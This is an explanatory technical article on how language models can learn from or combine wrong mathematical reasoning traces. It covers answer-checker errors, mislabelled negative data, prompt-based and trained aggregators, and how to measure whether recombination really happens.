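# Learning from Incorrect Reasoning Traces

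## What a wrong solution is and how a model can learn from one

Learning from incorrect reasoning traces is a family of machine learning methods that use a language model's failed solutions, which most training pipelines throw away. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A trace is the text the model writes when it works on a mathematics problem, from the first reasoning step to the final answer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same problem usually give different traces. Some models also have a thinking mode, in which they write long hidden working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before the solution.

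Many traces end in a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and 25,778 of the 48,000 traces were wrong. A standard pipeline would have deleted these wrong traces, which made up more than half of the total.

### Grading by the final answer

A program decides whether a trace is wrong by checking only its final answer. By convention, the model puts that answer in a box using a typesetting command. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a short search pattern then extracts the answer "regardless of how the model arrived at it". Lambert's example asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a trace scores 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on an open reasoning model from the Chinese company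 DeepSeek, uses the same kind of rule, but allows for some rounding and parses expressions with an algebra library. For programming problems, the code must pass a set of tests instead of matching a known answer.

A wrong trace is one whose final answer fails this check, whatever the quality of its steps. A two-page solution whose only error is in the last addition gets the same score of 0 as one with no valid steps.

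Rejection sampling uses the grade as a filter. The name comes from statistics, where, as Lambert explains, one draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and keeps only the draws that pass a test. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, give the version for language models. For a problem $x$, a model writes $K$ traces $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and the grader splits them into two groups:

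$$\mathcal{Y}^+(x) = \{y_k : \text{the final answer is correct}\}, \qquad \mathcal{Y}^-(x) = \{y_k : \text{the final answer is wrong}\}.$$

Developers still train on $\mathcal{Y}^+$ and discard $\mathcal{Y}^-$. For example, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, drew four traces per query and kept only those whose final answer passed the check. It also favoured queries whose surviving traces gave the same answer, as some protection against lucky guesses.

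The reason for the filter lies in how fine-tuning works. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to reproduce given texts token by token, and they measure its failure to do so with the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of a trace of $N$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training reduces the sum, which makes the model more likely to write that text. The formula contains no term for truth, so training reinforces a false multiplication in a trace just as it does a valid one. This is why current pipelines, according to Yu and colleagues, implicitly assume that the traces must be correct.

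The filter removes the most training data from the hardest problems. When Deng and colleagues sampled a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, it almost always failed on about 18% of the problems. If every trace for a problem is wrong, $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is empty and the problem drops out of training. Something similar happens with coding agents, which are models that repair software over many steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that failed runs make up a large portion of all runs on hard tasks and may still be partially correct.

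### Three wrong traces for one problem

A small counting problem shows what a wrong trace can contain. How many whole numbers from 1 to 999 have no repeated digit?

The correct solution counts the numbers by how many digits they have. There are 9 one-digit numbers. A two-digit number has 9 choices for its first digit (anything except 0) and 9 for its second (anything except the first digit, with 0 now allowed), which gives 81. There are 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 three-digit numbers, so the total is 738.

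Suppose a model writes three traces, each with one mistake:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 10 (wrong: includes 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Two-digit numbers | 81 | 9 × 8 = 72 (wrong: never allows 0 as second digit) | 81 |
| Three-digit numbers | 648 | 648 | 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 (wrong: allows 0 as first digit) |
| Final answer | 739 | 729 | 810 |

The grader rejects all three traces, so they form an all-wrong set, meaning a group of traces for one problem, none of which has the correct final answer. Yet each trace gets two of the three counts right. Adding the 9 from trace B to the 81 and 648 from trace A gives 738, which appears in none of the traces.

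Majority voting cannot find the correct answer here. It returns the final answer that occurs most often among the traces, and 739, 729 and 810 occur once each, so any tie-break returns a wrong answer. A larger set of wrong traces would not help, because voting can only return an answer that one of the traces already gives. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rules that score each trace and return the answer of the best one. Both kinds of rule discard the intermediate reasoning, and both have zero accuracy when every trace is wrong.

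The toy problem makes traces easy to combine for two reasons. Its three counts are independent, so a correct count from one trace fits into another without rewriting, and every count is right in at least two traces. If all three traces had allowed a leading zero, none would contain the number 648, and no combination of their parts would give 738. Real problems vary in how often traces share an error. Deng and colleagues found that wrong final answers generally become more varied as a problem's error rate rises (a correlation of 0.55). On some problems, though, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which suggests a shared misconception. There is less to gain from combining such traces.

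Final-answer grading can also pass a trace whose reasoning is wrong. Imagine a fourth trace that includes 0 among the one-digit numbers, getting 10, and then subtracts ten repeated-digit pairs instead of nine from the 90 two-digit numbers, getting 80. Its total is 10 + 80 + 648 = 738, so the grader passes it and rejection sampling adds it to the training set with both mistakes. *Shape of Thought* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on correct and incorrect solutions, inspected traces and also concluded that checking final answers is not the most reliable way to evaluate reasoning.

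### Three routes to a correct answer

An aggregator is a model or rule that takes several traces for one problem and returns one answer. Majority voting is the simplest example, but an aggregator can also be a language model that reads the traces and writes a new solution. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) distinguishes three ways such a model can reach a correct answer. In selection, it returns an answer that one of the traces already gives. In recombination, it builds a correct solution from correct parts of traces that are each wrong, as with 9, 81 and 648 above. A fresh solve is a new attempt that uses only the problem, and an aggregator in effect makes one whenever it ignores the traces in its prompt.

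On an all-wrong set, an aggregator cannot get a correct answer by selection. A correct answer can come from recombination or a fresh solve, and both can produce the same text. If an aggregator that has read traces A, B and C writes "9 + 81 + 648 = 738", it might have assembled the line from parts of those traces, or it might have written the same line without them.

Accuracy figures do not show whether recombination took place either. Suppose the model solves this problem on one attempt in four. Three independent attempts will then all fail about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). When they do, an aggregator that ignores them and tries again will still be right 25% of the time, while majority voting will score 0%. The aggregator recombined nothing in this example, even though the gap between the two scores looks like strong evidence that it did.

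A comparison with the same model's accuracy on the same problems without the traces is missing. Farmanfarmaian ran that comparison on competition problems and found that the model was less accurate when given four wrong traces than when it solved the problems from scratch. This is a net effect, so recombination may still have helped on some problems while the traces misled the model on others.

A model can combine correct parts of different wrong traces. To check that the test could detect this, Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer is a sum X + Y, with one wrong trace supplying X and another supplying Y. The model answered 77% of them correctly with the traces and none without. Recombination also occurred on a problem not constructed for this purpose, in earlier work where a model repeatedly merged its own solutions. When asked for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in the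 digit 1, the model combined correct steps from several flawed or partial traces and reached 103 through a solution whose structure none of them had. It is still unknown how often this happens on ordinary problems.

### Where wrong traces can enter

Researchers feed wrong traces to a model at four places, and what the model can take from them differs from one to the next.

The simplest method is to put the problem and several traces in the model's prompt and ask for a better solution, without changing the model's weights. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) told the model that "any, all, or none" of the attempts may be correct and asked it to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. Each added trace lengthens the prompt, and models tend to use long prompts less reliably.

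Test-time training temporarily changes the weights instead. Before answering a problem, the model trains for a few steps on the traces for that problem, using the next-token loss above. It then answers with only the problem in its prompt, so any benefit from the traces can only come from the changed weights.

Updating every weight for each new problem would be expensive, and for this reason Wu and colleagues train only a small add-on, a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the technique (the name is short for low-rank adaptation). A model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and adds a correction to it:

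$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000, which is 0.4% as many. In the original design $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins, and subtracting $\gamma BA$ restores the old model exactly. The saving need not cost accuracy: Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized reasoning datasets.

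Lasting fine-tuning uses the same loss, but on wrong traces from thousands of problems, and the model keeps the new weights afterwards. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the correct traces in their set of 48,000 and another on the wrong ones, then tested both on other problems. The wrong traces all have wrong final answers, so any benefit must come from the rest of the text, which might, for instance, teach the model to split a problem into cases.

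Fourth, a wrong solution can serve as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from grades on its own attempts. In the basic loop that Lambert describes, the model writes several traces for each question, training shifts the weights towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats. The reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. A common refinement, which Thinking Machines used, subtracts the average reward for the question from each trace's reward. If two of eight traces are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct trace counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes the wrong ones less likely.

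This penalty requires some correct traces for comparison. If every trace in a group is wrong, every reward is 0 and equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from the group. Even when the penalty works, it uses very little of the information in a trace. Thinking Machines estimate that a reward provides about one bit of information per trace, regardless of length, whereas supervised training can use every token.

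### Two questions

Asking whether wrong traces are useful is too vague to test, because the answer depends on the comparison. It helps to ask two things separately. Do wrong traces beat having no traces? And do they come close to correct ones? Let $A_{\text{none}}$, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and $A_{\text{correct}}$ be a model's accuracy on the same test problems with no traces, with wrong traces and with correct traces. Wrong traces beat having none if $A_{\text{wrong}} > A_{\text{none}}$. A natural measure of how close they come to correct ones is the share of the gain that they retain:

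$$R = \frac{A_{\text{wrong}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

If correct traces help, $R$ is 1 when wrong traces help just as much, 0 when they add nothing, and negative when they do harm. The formula has the same form as the usual measure in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker teacher that is often wrong.

Dividing $A_{\text{wrong}}$ by $A_{\text{correct}}$ is simpler but can make the wrong traces look more useful than they are. If a model scores 40% untrained, 41% after training on wrong traces and 42% after training on correct ones, the simple ratio is almost 98%, though the wrong traces produced only half the gain that the correct ones did. For their mathematics tests, Yu and colleagues report a simple ratio of 97.7% and a share of the gain of 94.7%, so their high ratio does not merely reflect the model's accuracy before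 training.

The baseline also depends on how the traces are used. For traces in the prompt, "no traces" means the same model solving the problem from scratch, while for lasting fine-tuning it means the model before training. Comparing wrong and correct traces in the prompt favors the correct ones, however good the wrong traces' steps are, because the aggregator can copy the answer from a correct trace. Test-time training has the same problem, since the model trains on traces for the very problem it is about to answer. Lasting fine-tuning avoids this as long as the test problems are new, so it offers the fairest comparison.

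## Checking that the solutions are wrong and how much of each is right

Every comparison of wrong traces with correct ones depends on labels assigned by a program that makes mistakes. A study of whether wrong traces help should therefore start by checking whether the traces labeled "wrong" are actually wrong.

Grading mistakes are mostly correct answers marked wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer. In one of the studies, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. Each rejected correct answer, called a false negative, puts a correct trace among the wrong ones.

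### Why a checker rejects a correct answer

The program has to find the answer in a trace before comparing it with the reference. Models often keep writing after they have given an answer. Farmanfarmaian found that 99.3% of a small model's traces did so, and that reading the last answer instead of the first would change the label of about 21% of them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

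The program may also find the answer but fail to match it to the reference. *TinyV* (2025), a study of such failures, describes a checker that treats "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x" as different because of the spaces. Another checker rejected an interval because the model wrote ∞ where the reference had +∞. How often this happens depends a lot on settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes that even on multiple-choice questions, a checker can miss a correct choice if the model writes the option's text instead of its letter.

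Checkers tend to miss more correct answers on harder datasets. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one widely used checker recognised 95% of correct answers on MATH but 86% on a newer collection, Skywork-OR1. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), Math-Verify, the checker chosen for that collection, can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Parsing can even change the reference answer, so the Skywork team first tests whether the model's answer and the reference match as plain text.

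Sometimes the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. One team in Gupta and Joshi's review built a deliberately bad training set from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were correct. They had been mismarked because the reference answers were incomplete or the comparisons failed.

Finally, a trace that reaches the developer's cap on tokens before giving an answer scores 0, even if every line up to that point is valid. When Farmanfarmaian had a reasoning-trained model solve problems from scratch with a cap of 16,384 tokens, 37 of 240 attempts ended this way. It makes sense to count these unfinished traces separately from traces with a wrong answer.

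### How a small error rate spoils a set of wrong traces

A checker that misses one correct answer in ten may be good enough for ranking models, but it can be very bad for collecting wrong traces. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy and $f$ the share of correct traces that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the share of rejected traces that are in fact correct is

$$c = \frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)}.$$

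The numerator grows with accuracy while the supply of truly wrong traces shrinks. With $f = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Model's accuracy | Rejected traces that are correct | Sets of four rejected traces with at least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% |
| 90% | 47% | 92% |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent. Real audits have found contamination on this scale. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

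These errors can produce false evidence of recombination. Suppose a trace reaches the correct answer but fails to put it in a box. The checker rejects the trace, and a researcher places it in an all-wrong set. An aggregator then copies the answer, adds the box and gets full marks. It appears to have built a correct solution from wrong ones, but it has only selected an existing answer. Farmanfarmaian reports that Qi and colleagues, who trained an aggregator called SSA, attributed most of its apparent recoveries from all-wrong sets to extraction failures.

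A wrong reference answer has the opposite effect, because the checker also rejects the correct answer when the aggregator gives it. So label errors can bias the results, and their net effect depends on which kind is more common.

An easy partial check is to grade every trace under two answer-extraction rules and keep only the sets that are all wrong under both. Of Farmanfarmaian's 220 all-wrong sets, 178 passed. Problems where most traces reach the same answer and the checker rejects it are also worth reading by hand, because either the model consistently makes the same error or the reference answer is wrong.

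### A "negative" dataset that may be mostly correct

The most striking case comes from a study of fine-tuning on wrong traces. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had an open model, Qwen3-8B, solve problems from a mathematics dataset and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They labelled a trace negative if its final answer did not match the reference. Then they asked a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to assign each negative trace to one category of error:

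| Category | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation system | 2,599 (71%) | 2,024 (23%) |
| Understanding | 435 (12%) | 1,056 (12%) |
| Special cases, such as hallucination | 301 (8%) | 1,137 (13%) |
| Logical | 195 (5%) | 4,116 (47%) |
| All others | 130 (4%) | 364 (4%) |
| Total | 3,660 | 8,697 |

The largest mathematics category has a vague name, but the prompt in the paper's appendix defines it through two subcategories, "Incorrect Ground Truth" and "Correct Answer Parsing Error". Both are grading errors, in which either the reference answer is wrong or the program misread a correct answer. If Gemini classified the traces correctly, about seven in ten of the "negative" mathematics traces were not wrong. Tian and colleagues nevertheless cite the table as evidence that negative traces contain a rich variety of errors.

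The 71% may be too high. Gemini gave each trace a single label, and the paper reports no human check of those labels. Language models also tend to be lenient graders. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a sample of MATH problems. Suppose Gemini was equally lenient and also caught every grading fault. The true share $x$ of mislabelled mathematics negatives would then satisfy $x + 0.336(1-x) = 0.71$, which gives about 56%. This correction is rough because the 33.6% comes from a different model and task.

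The counts in the table roughly match the number of negative traces in the training sets, so this problem probably affects the fine-tuning results too. The mathematics results may largely compare correct traces with other correct traces, rather than with wrong ones. The MMLU traces give a cleaner test, because Gemini attributed 77% of them to real errors.

### How much of a wrong trace is right

Once the labels are sound, the next step is to measure how much usable reasoning the wrong traces contain. In the largest audit, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 wrong traces from each of their datasets for *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Two open models judged whether the intermediate reasoning was correct, using five grades: yes, mostly yes, partial, no and unclear. Qwen3-32B graded 91% of the traces "yes" or "mostly yes", and Qwen2.5-32B graded 82% that way. The researchers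 then checked 200 grades from each judge by hand and found 3 mistakes by Qwen3 (1.5%) and 15 by Qwen2.5 (7.5%). These error rates are just large enough to explain the gap between the two judges.

The 91% and 82% figures are shares of traces, not of steps, and a trace could be graded "mostly yes" despite several bad steps. Mislabelled traces could also raise the figures, because a correct trace that the checker rejected should be graded "yes". If a trace is actually wrong, its reasoning can be right throughout only if the error comes at the very end, so the traces graded "yes" are a good place to look for false negatives.

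Smaller samples are less encouraging. For *Shape of Thought*, researchers read ten wrong traces from each of two models. Thirteen had only minor problems (six from one model and seven from the other), and the other seven were entirely incorrect. The error categories of Tian and colleagues also suggest that simple slips are rare. Of the 1,061 mathematics traces that remain after excluding grading faults, Gemini attributed 41% to misunderstanding the problem and under 3% to calculation errors.

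A more exact measure is the position of the first error. *Shape of Thought* includes a few wrong traces with a label on every step. One problem asks how many whole numbers between 100 and 200 leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. The trace correctly writes these numbers as $24k + r$, with $r$ from 0 to 5, and sets the right bounds. It then counts four numbers for every $r$, for a total of 24. But $r = 5$ gives five numbers, including 101, so the correct answer is 25. The first error is in the fourth of five steps, and another trace that counts the numbers for $r = 5$ correctly could repair it.

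Other labelled traces go wrong much sooner, with the first error at the second step on a course-selection problem, a nested sum, a rounding problem and an arithmetic puzzle. A "partly correct" trace may therefore contain only one correct step. These traces were chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how often errors come early.

The position of the first error can also understate how much of a trace is useful. Tian and colleagues print a trace for a problem about a graph of the distance a car has travelled. The vertical axis is labelled at every second grid line, in steps of 40 miles, so the grid lines are 20 miles apart. The model takes them to be 40 miles apart, which doubles every distance it computes. It gets 320 miles in 5 hours, or 64 miles per hour, when the correct answer is 32. Almost every number after the first mistake is wrong, but nearly every inference is valid. The model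 divides total distance by total time, and it confirms its total by adding up the hourly distances.

Whether this trace counts as mostly right depends on its use. An aggregator that copies 320 miles will get the wrong answer, and the model's own check makes that number look more reliable. A model trained on the trace may still learn how to find an average speed in other problems. A single percentage for "correct reasoning" cannot cover both uses, so an audit should record both where the first error occurs and whether each later step follows from the ones before it.

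### Natural and picked all-wrong sets

How researchers collect wrong traces affects which problems the traces come from. They can sample a few traces per problem and keep the problems on which all of them fail. These natural all-wrong sets come mostly from problems the model can rarely or never solve. Researchers can also sample many traces, discard the correct ones and assemble sets from the rest. These picked sets can come from problems the model usually solves.

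Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time. Four random attempts will all fail with probability $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, so only about one set in 39 will be all wrong naturally. But 40 attempts will yield about 16 wrong traces, from which a researcher can form 1,820 different all-wrong sets of four.

The effect on a benchmark is large. Suppose the model solves half of 100 problems 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time:

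| | Natural sets (four attempts, all wrong) | Picked sets (four wrong traces out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with 60% accuracy | about 1 | 50 |
| Problems with 2% accuracy | about 46 | 50 |
| Accuracy of a fresh solve on these problems | 3.6% | 31% |

With no help from the traces, an aggregator would therefore score 31% on the picked sets but only 3.6% on the natural ones.

Farmanfarmaian reports picking sets in this way. Of 60 competition problems, 55 supplied at least one all-wrong set, and the same model's accuracy from scratch averaged 27.7% across these problems. *Shape of Thought* also picked its wrong traces, drawing 64 attempts per problem and selecting one correct and one wrong trace where possible. For one model, this gave correct traces for 5,809 of 7,500 problems and wrong traces for 6,076. At least 4,385 problems therefore had both, which means at least 72% of the wrong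 traces came from problems that the model had also solved. These traces are useful for comparing correct and wrong reasoning on the same problems, but much less useful for learning what happens on problems that the model cannot solve.

Even a real benefit on picked sets may not carry over to those harder problems. If a model usually solves a problem, it can produce every step of a correct solution, and its failures may be slips in different places. On a problem it never solves, every trace may lack the same idea, which recombining the traces would not supply. Picked sets therefore tend to make both recombining traces and solving from scratch easier.

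Natural sets have their own flaws. A model can fail several attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 17% of the time. The training run of Hou and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They used about 138,000 traces at eight per problem, which implies roughly 17,000 problems. The model solved about 10,000 of these at least once, leaving some 7,000 with eight wrong traces each. After training, the model solved 14,512 of the problems when given up to 128 attempts at each, including at least 4,500 or so that had yielded only wrong traces before. Training had improved the model, so extra attempts were not the only reason, but most of those 7,000 problems were evidently not far out of reach.

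Natural sets also accumulate problems with wrong reference answers. If a reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct trace and the problem looks unsolvable. Suppose 2% of problems have a wrong reference and the model never solves 5% of the others. Wrong references would then account for 29% of the problems that appear unsolved. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that checking errors cluster by problem, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight traces for the same problem, though some of that correlation may reflect shared difficulty. References therefore most need checking by hand for problems that no trace solves.

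### Finding the answer by elimination

Wrong answers can also reveal the right one. If the aggregator knows that every answer it sees is wrong, it needs only one to solve a yes-or-no question, or three different ones to solve a question with four options. It can do this without any valid reasoning from the traces, and even without understanding the question. With four options, two different wrong answers still raise the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%.

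With more wrong traces, it is more likely that their answers cover all three wrong options and reveal the right one by elimination. If wrong answers fall evenly and independently on the three wrong options, four traces cover all three 44% of the time, and eight cover them 88% of the time. In practice, wrong answers often cluster on one tempting option, so the true figures are probably lower.

The aggregator must also know or infer that every trace is wrong. A prompt can reveal this directly. So can training, because a model that sees only all-wrong sets can learn to avoid any answer it is shown. Wu and colleagues include the four-option science questions of GPQA-diamond among their all-wrong test sets, with eight wrong traces per question. Their larger model scored 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so there is no sign that their models used elimination.

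The issue largely doesn't arise with problems that have open answers. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ruling out four of them still leaves 996.

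## Asking a model to combine wrong solutions

An aggregator that works in the prompt reads a problem $x$ and $m$ traces, then writes a new solution $\tilde{y}$. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues,

$$y_i \sim p_\theta(y \mid x) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m, \qquad \tilde{y} \sim p_\phi(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_m).$$

The model $p_\theta$ generates the traces, and the aggregator $p_\phi$ takes them as input. Both can be the same model, in which case solving and aggregating differ only in the prompt.

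The instruction is usually short. Zhao and colleagues present the problem and the attempts, then write "Carefully review the provided solutions, using them as starting points" and request one complete, correct solution. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, give more detailed directions. They ask the model to check steps shared by all the traces only briefly, since these are probably correct, and to concentrate on the steps where the traces differ. If every version of a disputed step is wrong, the model should supply its own. This works well when each trace has a different error, but it is riskier when all the traces share a misconception, because the model then checks the faulty step only briefly.

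### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

Majority voting and selection by a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions) always fail when every trace in a set is wrong. Their accuracy on a benchmark therefore cannot exceed the share of sets with at least one correct trace. An aggregator that writes its own solution can exceed that share, because it can give an answer that appears in none of the traces.

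Removing the ceiling does not guarantee better results. Zhao and colleagues gave an untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, sets of eight of its own traces on problems from four mathematics competitions, and it did worse than voting on two of the competitions. On AIME 2024 it scored 63.6%, while voting scored 67.9% and a reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 56.6%.

In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define the refinement gap as the aggregator's accuracy minus the accuracy of voting on the same traces. They measured it for models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that it tended to be larger from about 14 billion upwards. It had little to do with how well a model solved problems in single attempts. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 54.4% of AIME 2024 problems in single attempts, yet its gap averaged −0.8 points over two years of the competition. A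 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training solved only 18.6%, but its gap averaged +3.1 points.

### Training an aggregator

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to aggregate solutions. They drew 128 traces for each problem and divided them into 16 sets of eight. The aggregator wrote eight solutions for each set, and each solution received the usual reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

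They call a set easy if its most common answer is correct and hard if it is wrong. All-wrong sets are therefore always hard, but so are sets in which a correct minority is outvoted. Hard sets rarely produce a reward, although they seem the natural ones to train on because voting already handles the easy ones. If the aggregator gets a set right in 1% of its attempts, all eight attempts will fail 92% of the time ($0.99^8$), and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes.

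The effect on accuracy was large. The table averages the scores on the four competitions:

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all available) | 43.0% |

Training on hard sets alone achieved almost nothing, but adding even a few easy sets restored most of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, but there may be another explanation. The most common answer in a hard set is always wrong, so a model trained only on hard sets could learn to avoid common answers, which would hurt it on ordinary sets. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

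With the 50% mix, the trained aggregator scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.9% for voting. At least one of the eight traces was correct 61.4% of the time, so better selection could account for the whole improvement.

Wang and colleagues avoided sparse rewards by using a teacher. Their student, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote four traces for each problem, and a stronger model read them and wrote a refined solution. The student then learned to reproduce that solution through supervised fine-tuning, which provides a training signal on every token, even for problems on which the student would never have earned a reward. They kept sets in which all four traces were wrong so that the student would learn to build new solutions and not only select existing ones. However, the teacher may have solved some of those problems itself, in which case its solutions are poor examples of how to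 combine wrong traces.

Half of the 368,000 training examples were ordinary solutions written without any traces to read. A smaller experiment with 20,000 examples per model shows why the mix matters. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Training examples | Single attempt | Aggregating four traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solutions only | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Refined solutions only | 26.4% | 45.0% |
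| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% |

The model trained only on refined solutions slightly outscored the model trained only on ordinary ones, even though it had much worse traces to work with. Aggregation therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, but it accounted for only a small part of the total improvement. Averaged over five benchmarks, the full training raised the student's single-attempt accuracy from 35.9% to 64.3%, while its advantage over voting grew from zero to 3.1 points.

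### Aggregating repeatedly

A prompt has room for only a few long traces. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, get around this limit by aggregating small random groups many times. In their main experiments the procedure is:

1. The model writes $N = 16$ independent solutions, which form the first population.
2. A program draws 16 groups of $K = 4$ solutions at random from the population. A solution can appear in several groups.
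3. The model reads the problem and one group at a time and writes a new solution for each. The 16 new solutions replace the old population.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program returns one solution at random.

A 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 in single attempts, 56.5% after one round of aggregation and 73.2% after the full procedure. Voting over 160 solutions, which takes a similar amount of computation, reached 68.3%.

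This can help even when most of the solutions are wrong. Suppose one of the 16 solutions is correct, and the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time when its group includes that solution and never otherwise. Each group has a one in four chance of including it, so the next population will contain 2.4 correct solutions on average (16 × 0.25 × 0.6). Voting would probably have discarded the lone correct answer, but combining solutions usually increases the number of correct ones. The first round leaves no correct solutions only about 7% of the time ($0.85^{16}$).

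If every solution in the population is wrong, combining them helps only if it produces a new correct answer. To check whether this happened, one can track the share of problems with at least one correct solution. On the mathematics benchmarks, this share stayed roughly constant from round to round, while the accuracy of individual solutions rose towards it. On programming problems, the share fell by 6 to 8%. Repetition thus seems mostly to spread correct answers that were already present. Some all-wrong populations could still have gained a correct solution without changing the share, if about as many other problems lost their only one.

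Venkatraman and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at aggregation. They trained the same model to solve problems without candidate solutions, then ran the ten-round procedure with it. The trained model did worse than the original on four of five benchmarks. They attribute this to training on prompts that contained only a problem, whereas aggregation prompts also contain four long solutions. When half of the training prompts included four solutions, the resulting model beat the ordinarily trained one on all five benchmarks and the original on four.

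Less variety among traces may also contribute. In *Compute as Teacher* (2026), Jayalath, Goel and colleagues report that a model's traces become more alike as reinforcement learning proceeds, which leaves an aggregator fewer disagreements to work with.

### How often all-wrong sets yield a correct answer

Wang and colleagues grouped their test problems by how many of the four traces were correct. With three or four correct, every method was almost always right. With one correct, the trained aggregator scored 60.2% and voting scored 18.8%. With none correct, the aggregator scored 5.9%, ranging from 3.4% on MATH-500 (500 of the MATH competition problems) to 9.0% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition than the AIME.

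When only one of the four traces is correct, voting succeeds mostly by luck. If the program breaks ties at random, the correct answer wins a quarter of the time when the three wrong answers all differ, and never when two of them agree. A score of 18.8% would mean that the wrong answers all differed in about three quarters of these sets. The aggregator only had to recognise the correct trace to do much better.

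The drop from 60.2% to 5.9% suggests that the aggregator succeeds mostly by selecting a correct attempt. However, some of the drop must come from difficulty, since problems the model gets wrong on all four attempts are harder on average. The 5.9% also doesn't measure recombination alone, because it includes problems the model would have solved on a fresh attempt and may include correct traces that the grader had marked wrong.

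Jayalath and colleagues had a model read eight of its own traces for each MATH-500 problem and write a new solution. On about 1% of all problems, the new solution was correct although all eight traces were wrong. This figure looks lower, but it is a share of all problems, not just those with eight wrong traces. If one problem in ten had eight wrong traces, the model would have solved 10% of those problems.

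By default, Jayalath and colleagues give their aggregator only the traces, not the problem. The traces often restate the problem, however, so the aggregator can still attempt a fresh solution. To check that it was using the traces, they compared eight traces with one. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 80% with one trace and to 85% with eight, compared with 81% for voting. This is good evidence that more traces help, but the benchmark is easy enough that most sets contain a correct trace, so the test provides little evidence about sets in which every trace is wrong.

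The method is mainly meant for training. The aggregated answer is used in place of a missing reference answer, and each trace gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches. In mathematics, if the aggregator finds the correct answer in an all-wrong set, no trace matches it, so all eight rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal. If the aggregator instead repeats one of the wrong answers, training rewards the traces that gave it.

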